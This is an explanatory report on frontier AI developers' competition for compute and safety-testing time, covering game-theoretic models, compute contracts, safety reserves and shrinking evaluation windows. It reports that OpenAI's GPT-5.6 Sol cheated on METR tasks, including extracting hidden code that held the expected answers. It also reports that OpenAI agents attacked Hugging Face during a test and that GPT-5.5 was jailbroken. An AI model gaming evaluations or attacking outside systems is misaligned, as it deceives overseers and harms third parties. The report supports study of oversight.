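# Coordination among AI developers competing for scarce compute or safety-testing time

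## What AI developers compete for, and what they share

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. These developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and for two scarce inputs. One is compute, the chips, power and running time used to train, study, test and serve models. The other is the time and skilled labour needed to examine a model before anyone relies on it. Coordination here means any arrangement, written or unwritten, under which rivals hold back together, for instance by all testing for longer or all delaying a training run.

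### The developers and the distance between them

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists four American-owned companies as the biggest AI laboratories: Anthropic, under Dario Amodei; OpenAI, under Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, co-founded and chaired by Demis Hassabis; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta also builds models near the frontier. China's developers are technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

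Amodei put numbers on the distances in November 2026, when he explained why a six-week delay to one of Anthropic's training runs was a substantial concession. US companies, he said, are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He had a reason to make the gaps sound small, since small gaps make a delay look generous. Independent measurements agree with him all the same. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just behind a tie for first place between another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later the two leaders were newer models from Anthropic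 and OpenAI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

How far Chinese models trail American ones is harder to estimate. Epoch's average is about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues for adding roughly two more, because Epoch dates models by public release and US companies often keep their best models in-house for months. The Business Times's *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) carried a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on one benchmark. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the best American model at 65 points and the best Chinese one at 47 on a broader index. Neither figure converts easily into months, and rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July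 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model goes through four stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of text and other data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. This occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Both the attempts and the training use compute.

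The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. The last stage is release to customers, after which every answer to a customer also uses compute. The wait before release can be long. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from February to June 2026.

Testers can usefully examine saved copies of a half-trained model, the finished model before staff start using it, and the version meant for customers. A single check just before release would come too late to prevent harm the model does while it is still inside the company. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei has since proposed that developers assess risk whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, as Diario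 TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Internal deployment also matters because a model that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor, which may then do the same job better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei distinguishes ordinary help from the full loop, in which an AI builds the next one without human involvement. Even ordinary help seems to speed up research. METR, an evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. A developer that keeps a new model from its own engineers during testing therefore gives up research progress as well as sales.

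### Compute and testing time

Compute is scarce, but a company can usually get more by paying more to buy or rent chips, or by taking them from another of its own teams. Money is not always enough, because governments restrict who may buy chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that the leading US companies have around 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips.

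The testing window is the time in which testers can examine a model before release or internal use, and money can widen it only up to a point. A developer can hire more testers and run more tests in parallel, but nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. When testers find a fault, engineers need time to repair it, and the testers must then check the repaired version. A company also cannot save unused testing time from a quiet spring for a model that arrives in the autumn, although building test questions and tools in advance helps a great deal.

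How much a developer loses by testing for another day depends on its rivals. A company with the best model and no close challenger loses the extra revenue it would have earned that day. Once a competitor has released an equally good model, the company also loses customers to it each day, some of whom will stay with the competitor. Six weeks of testing uses up half of a three-month lead, or all of a six-week lead.

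Release dates from November 2026 illustrate the pressure on developers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released new flagship models on the 9th and OpenAI on the 17th, while Google released three models between the 10th and the 18th. These dates do not prove that anyone cut a test short, but a company that held its model back for two weeks that month would have seen two rivals launch in the meantime. Amodei has claimed that the four-month hold on Mythos probably used up a good part of Anthropic's lead of several months, a remark that Tech Trenches quotes with some scorn in *Same Song, New Ticker*. The estimate is the company's own, but it is roughly what one would expect from a delay of that length.

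### The testers

Developers test their own models, and independent organisations called third-party evaluators also test them with the developer's permission. These include METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and wanted them to examine the training process as well as the finished model.

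Two government bodies matter most: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that by November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

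Outside testing before release is now normal among the major developers. The commentator thezvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that the tests have any power to constrain developers. He adds that embedded evaluators have so far not received the full access the companies promised.

### Externalities, prisoner's dilemmas and assurance problems

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one who made the decision. Suppose a developer skips two weeks of security tests and gains two weeks of sales. A criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital pays for the damage. Rival developers may be harmed too, if customers lose trust in AI products generally or a government restricts the whole industry. A danger that one developer creates for its rivals and the public is called a shared hazard. A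 company that counts only its own gains and losses will test too little, even if it has no competitors.

One company's safety work can also benefit others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventor publishes it. He also reports that rivals adopt responsible practices when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that there is also a commercial race to the bottom.

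Competition adds a further difficulty because each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose companies A and B each have a finished model and can either test it for three more months or release it immediately. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn 10 each. If only one releases immediately, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Each immediate release also risks an accident, whose expected cost falls equally on both companies. The table shows A's result, using invented figures, for a small accident cost and a larger one.

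| What the companies do | A's result if each rushed release costs both companies 2 | A's result if each rushed release costs both companies 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 10 | 10 |
| A rushes, B tests | 12 | 9 |
| A tests, B rushes | 2 | −1 |
| Both rush | 6 | 0 |

When the loss from an accident is small, A does better by rushing whatever B does. A gets 12 instead of 10 if B tests, and 6 instead of 2 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 6, although each would have got 10 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting (here, by rushing) whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

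The larger loss from an accident turns the game into an assurance problem, in which each company would test if it were sure that the other would. If B tests, A now prefers to test as well, since 10 beats 9. If B rushes, A still prefers to rush, because 0 is better than −1. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing brings A an average of 10*p* − (1 − *p*) and rushing brings 9*p*, so testing is better only when *p* is above one half. Both companies may therefore rush, even though each would rather they both tested, because neither is confident enough that the other will test.

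The remedy depends on which of these situations the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will test still earns more by rushing (12 against 10 in the example). Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine, a legal ban, or customers who refuse to buy untested models. In an assurance problem, good information may be enough, because both developers already want restraint. An inspector they both trust, or a common date before which neither will release, can bring it about.

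The example also shows how a change in the accident cost can turn one situation into the other. Leaving accident costs aside, A gains 4 by rushing when its rival tests, and saves 6 by rushing when its rival rushes. Below an accident cost of 4, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma; between 4 and 6, they face an assurance problem; above 6, each would test regardless of the other. The companies act on the cost they believe in, so evidence about danger can partly substitute for a law. If developers disagree about the danger, one may be waiting for assurance that others will test while another would rush regardless. With five or more competitors, a single company that would rush regardless may be enough to make the others less willing to test.

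The companies' public statements fit an assurance problem fairly well. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, and on a single Saturday in September the leaders of all four companies on Berkowitz's list endorsed a slower pace. But these statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make a conditional pledge just as easily, expecting never to have to keep it. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's pledge. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to acting on the endorsements.

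### The employees' statement of July 2026

Two months before those endorsements, employees of frontier AI companies had described the problem themselves in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement with 1,171 signatures. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and a Google vice president for AI safety. The signers warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

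The request is modest. It commits no employer to anything, and it concerns the means of slowing down, not a decision to do so. It is useful evidence because the signatories see the pressure from the inside, and some of them help to set the pace. Their personal comments beneath the statement bear on whether they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which companies would hold back if they could count on one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which would be true in either game. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. Common knowledge would help companies a good deal in the second game but little in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman added that he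 would like the developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

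## How scarce compute is divided among rivals and inside each company

Companies usually keep the terms of their compute deals private, but two frontier developers had to disclose theirs in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer SpaceXAI, and Anthropic both sold shares to the public for the first time, and US law requires a company that does so to file a prospectus, a detailed account of its finances and risks. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, describes in unusual detail how a developer that rents its compute obtains it. OpenAI also relies on other companies' data centres, but it plans to delay its own listing until 2027.

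### Chips, memory and power

Rivals that use different brands of chip still depend on the same few factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's prospectus lists its dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make in large quantities.

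Waiting for electricity can delay a data centre for years. Microsoft withdrew from a deal to be the main tenant of a flagship Nscale data centre after grid connection delays pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026). Some developers plan to generate their own power instead, but gas turbine manufacturers reportedly hold orders for more than 100 gigawatts and can build 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power* reports that Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators, which another company had placed about two years earlier, for a reported $3.4 billion.

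*Future in motion*, by Muppidi and Huang, reports that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, enough electricity for every home in Chicago, and aims to double that in 2027. It also quotes Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, calling compute "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

### Contracts, loans and leases

Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so an AI developer must forecast how much compute it will need before it knows what its next models can do or how many people will pay for them. Late in 2025 Anthropic found that its forecast had been too low. Its coding tool had become so popular that the company limited free use of its products and raised some prices.

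The developer then reserves capacity under long-term contracts. Four of Anthropic's largest contracts are with companies that build competing models. The table combines the amounts given by Muppidi and Huang with the exit terms in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's agreed spending | Can a party leave early? | Does the supplier own part of Anthropic? |
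|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Mostly not | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Mostly not | Yes |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Mostly not | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | None reported |

Anthropic also rents from "neoclouds", younger companies that specialise in compute, such as Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda. By 10 November its commitments came to about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Some of the capacity may never arrive. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted $213.8 billion in arrangements that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone has a right to terminate.

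Chip and cloud companies often provide the money that a developer then spends with them. Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services. The 2026 arrangements are larger and more complex. In one, worth $63 billion, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom produces Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

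Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, in which case Broadcom can also get shares at a discount. A developer with such terms has a financial reason to avoid any pause long enough to reduce its revenue.

The last route is to run data centres directly. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners supply land, power and operations while Anthropic leases the chips itself. The company says it wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Anthropic still owns very little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million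 on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion in signed leases that had yet to begin. Some of the power agreements run for 20 years.

This affects whether a developer can afford to slow down. Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed to compute however little it uses, while many of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company in this position needs a steady supply of new models to pay for its compute.

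The pressure from a short delay is easy to overstate. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers instead, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It could afford a six-week delay, but a year without a new model would be much harder to sustain.

### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's use of Google's chips had already made it dependent on another frontier developer. Its 2026 contracts with SpaceX increased that dependence, because SpaceX can take the capacity back. In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and soon added part of Colossus 2. SpaceX had been moving its own training to Colossus 2 and described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion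 a Month*. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), says that Grok 5 is being trained at Colossus 2 while Anthropic leases capacity there.

Anthropic's deal to rent computing capacity from SpaceX initially cost $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later amendments raised the rent to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either company can end one contract on 90 days' notice starting in January 2027 and the other starting in March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the first block of capacity as early as April. Musk said SpaceX asked for the short term because "I thought we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

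Ninety days is not long to replace that much compute. At the full rate, SpaceX charges about $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's expected payments under its firm longer-term contracts at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, and noted that SpaceX could withdraw before the replacement capacity arrives. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but based this on the smaller contract of May. The estimate also covers costs such as duplicate capacity and slower service, so it holds only if Anthropic can find somewhere to move.

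SpaceX would lose revenue too. A single customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, brought in 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter. This mutual dependence makes a sudden break less likely, but it protects Anthropic only while SpaceX values the rent more than using the chips for Grok. In November, after an unconfirmed report that the deal would end by mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report of either side giving notice.

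Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies Google, Amazon or Microsoft could favour their own models in pricing or access to compute. Google and Amazon will hold shares without votes on ordinary company business, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Any influence they have over Anthropic therefore comes mainly through supply and finance. Anthropic reduces the risk with software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. None of these sources reports a supplier using its position to make Anthropic slow down or skip a safety measure.

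### The division inside a company

Once a developer has its compute, its own teams compete for it. Large training runs and serving customers both require compute. Researchers also need chips for smaller experiments that show which methods are worth using in the next large run. The company's engineers use compute whenever they work with its models. Safety researchers need it to test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work inside, and try out safeguards.

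In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. Managers can move chips between uses, so a shortage in one part of the business affects the rest. Most of the SpaceX capacity went to subscribers, and Anthropic doubled some of their usage limits when the capacity arrived, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. If SpaceX took the chips back, Anthropic would have to restore the old limits or take compute from research.

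Safety research is in a weak position when competing for compute. A manager can see what an hour of chip time earns from customers, and Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* cites an analysis in which every server Anthropic switches on sooner could be extremely profitable. An hour spent looking for hidden faults in a model earns nothing that day, and its main benefit may be preventing an accident. Unless someone sets compute aside for it, safety work is easy to postpone.

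OpenAI made the best-known attempt to set compute aside. In July 2023 it formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute the company had already secured. The promise did not cover compute acquired later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 per cent of it.

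The team seems not to have received even that. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. After OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing the 20 per cent. OpenAI had set no public schedule for handing over the compute, so outsiders could not easily tell when it had fallen behind.

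Outsiders still know little about how much developers devote to safety. Anthropic's $9.7 billion figure combines everything from training runs to safety experiments, and no frontier developer appears to publish its safety share regularly. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. A published percentage would be of limited use because much of the work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could raise its reported safety share by relabelling such work.

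### What a reserve costs in time

Suppose a training run would take 12 weeks using all of a company's chips. If the company reserves 10 per cent of them for safety research, the run has nine-tenths of the chips and takes 12 ÷ 0.9, or 13.3 weeks. With 20 per cent reserved, it takes 15 weeks. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would bring the total to 18 weeks, the same as reserving a third of the chips.

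Reserving a third of the fleet for safety researchers gives them as much compute as the whole fleet would provide in six weeks, but most of it comes before the new model exists, so they have to work on older models or half-trained copies. A delay after training gives testers time with the finished model, while the company can keep using most of its chips to earn money. A delay before training doesn't give them access to the new model, and it gives them extra compute only if the company chooses to provide it.

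Companies never put every chip into one run, so the arithmetic exaggerates the effect on training. A developer could instead take the 20 per cent from the compute that serves customers and finish on time, but it would lose sales. Rivals could also avoid most of the competitive disadvantage by all reserving compute. If every company reserved 20 per cent, a 12-week run would take each of them 15 weeks, and none would fall behind the others.

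### The price of compute and the safety tax

Cheaper compute could improve safety by letting companies afford more safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when it does. Each competitor buys compute and divides it between improving performance and improving safety. A competitor's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms every competitor. In the basic version of the model, any competitor can cause a disaster.

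If *P* is the compute spent on performance and *S* the compute spent on safety, the model sets

performance = *B* × *P*ᵝ

safety = *A* × *S*ᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the competitor is at each task. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ (theta) describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. It represents the "safety tax", the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Safety is expressed as the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it.

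Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a company doubles both *P* and *S*. Its safety odds are multiplied by 2 to the power of α − θβ, so the company becomes safer if that exponent is positive and more dangerous if it is negative. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition applies to the race as a whole when the competitors are identical. More expensive compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

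If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1. When the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1 (a 90 per cent chance), doubling all compute raises them to 10.7 to 1 (91.5 per cent) if θ is 0.5, but lowers them to 6.4 to 1 (about 86 per cent) if θ is 2. The company doubles its safety compute in both cases, but in the second the model becomes more dangerous faster than the extra research can make it safe.

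A discount for one competitor has less predictable effects. A very large one makes the race safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured company can spend freely on safety. A small one can make the race less safe. When θ is high, giving a moderate discount to the more productive competitor is safer than giving it to the weaker one, but in the example the researchers plot, giving no discount is safer still.

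Helping the more cautious company doesn't reliably improve safety either. It does if only the winner can cause a disaster and the less cautious company greatly underestimates how hard safety is. If the companies differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less cautious one, because it is more likely to cut safety when it falls behind and a discount eases some of the pressure to do so.

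This complicates any claim that Google or Amazon promotes safety by financing Anthropic. Their support is large, but Anthropic's rivals have not given up, so the model's result for an overwhelming subsidy does not apply. The model is also very simple, with compute as the only input and competitors who choose once, simultaneously, and cannot drop out. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them in general. Most importantly, nobody has reliably measured θ for frontier models. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that new abilities bring new dangers, which would make θ positive, but it cannot show whether θ is above or below the dividing line.

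### Caps, reserved shares and a joint project

Because every frontier model needs compute, rivals could jointly restrain development by limiting how much they use. The simplest method is a cap on the number of calculations that may go into one training run. Companies would have to agree on what counts toward the cap, including reinforcement learning and any training on an older model's output, and someone would have to check compliance. The companies would also have to lower the cap from time to time, since better methods get more capability from the same compute. A company could still use its remaining chips to serve customers, which would limit what it gives up.

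Governments have already based rules on the number of calculations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither rule limits the size of a run, and no frontier developer appears to have accepted a limit from its rivals.

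A common safety reserve would need an agreed definition of safety work and a stated total on which to base each company's share. OpenAI's promise shows why the total matters, because a percentage of the compute a company has today becomes a smaller part of its compute as it grows. The rivals would also need to produce regular accounts that an outsider could inspect. Part of the reserve could go to third-party evaluators, who often lack their own compute. So far companies have made such promises only individually, and only OpenAI's has a known outcome.

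The most ambitious idea is for rivals to pool their compute in one project and stop racing. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, this would resemble the overwhelming subsidy, with a single leader free to spend on safety. It would also concentrate a great deal of power, and the project's mistakes could be harder to catch if no independent rival were left. The companies would have to settle who controls the models and who gets the profits. They would also have to deal with contracts that run for a decade or more, and with compute suppliers that are competitors, shareholders or both.

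OpenAI came closest to offering this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. It has never publicly invoked the clause. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, pools computing resources from public bodies and companies, but it gives them to academic researchers and leaves the frontier developers' own fleets separate. SpaceX and Anthropic remain competitors but have gone further in sharing chips than any of these schemes.

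## How testing time is set, and why it shrinks

A developer sets its own testing time when it chooses a release date. Testers get the time between the day a usable version of the model exists and that date. No American law sets a minimum. If training finishes late or testers find a fault, the developer must move the date or shorten the tests, and a close rival gives it a good reason to keep the date.

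### GPT-5.6 Sol from checkpoint to release

OpenAI followed the usual steps with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in the summer of 2026. Once OpenAI had a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), its staff compared the model's abilities with the levels in the Preparedness Framework. This is the company's frontier safety policy, its published rules on which abilities require which safeguards. OpenAI treated Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in AI self-improvement.

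Third-party evaluators then examined it. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets outside software send the model tasks and receive its answers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, used a version without guardrails. That version scored 68.3 per cent on a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge, against 59.7 per cent for the previous model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

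OpenAI next released Sol to a limited group as a preview and continued testing with partners during that period, before general release. A staged release gives testers more time with the finished model while some customers are already using it, so a company gives up less revenue than it would by holding the model back entirely. However, the preview group is exposed to any fault that the earlier tests missed.

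METR also had difficulty estimating Sol's "time horizon" because the model cheated. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

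METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. When an evaluator's own measurement fails, it has to rely more on information from the company it is evaluating.

METR had no power to stop the release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public facts, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

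UK AISI had no such power over GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, either. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault and that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. The repair may well have worked, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify the final version before OpenAI released it.

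Governments have other ways to intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That decision applied to one model and gave testers no general right to more time.

### How long testers have had

Few evaluators publish how many days they had to test a model, though METR reported receiving GPT-5 four weeks before release. The best-known figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. *Lab Behavior & Industry* quotes one evaluator who told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important". Another said that testers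 had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

| Model | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI and outside testers | About six months in all |
| o3 (2025) | Some testers | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AISI | Six hours to find a jailbreak; no check of the final version |
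| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | METR gives no length |

These figures don't show a steady decline, because METR had longer with GPT-5 than some testers had with o3, which came out earlier. The drop from six months to less than a week also overstates the change, since six months covers the whole testing effort and less than a week is what some testers received. Automation can save time too, although it helps most with dangers testers already know how to look for. All five models are OpenAI's, so the table cannot show whether OpenAI's rivals allow more time.

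By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited the number of requests. Tests were also using more compute as models took on longer tasks.

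A limit on requests can greatly reduce how much testing an evaluator can finish in a given period. Suppose an evaluator wants a model to attempt 200 tasks five times each, or 1,000 attempts. If the connection allows 50 attempts a day, the test takes 20 days, or 80 days if four testers share the connection equally. An evaluator with four weeks would then finish about a third of the test, and would probably drop the longest tasks first, although those may reveal the most about dangerous abilities.

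New tests can be expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would turn the test into an attack on other people's systems.

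Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the windows are short and the connections restricted because developers give access voluntarily and evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who demands two more weeks, or publishes an embarrassing result, risks getting less access to the next model. Axios relied on a few testers, some of them unnamed, and testers naturally want more access. But their account fits the terms METR disclosed and UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.5.

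### The American order and the European code

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to develop a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for examining the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

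Thirty days is therefore a maximum. A developer can offer three days, or none, and stay within the order's terms, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or permit. The period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. A developer can use the time in between for further tests, as OpenAI did with Sol, but the order doesn't require it to.

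An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for review. Industry figures and Trump's adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, lobbied against it. Sacks later called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also expected the review to cover only models with a marked jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos. If a review never delays a release, testers must finish in the time the company had already allowed or stop before they are done.

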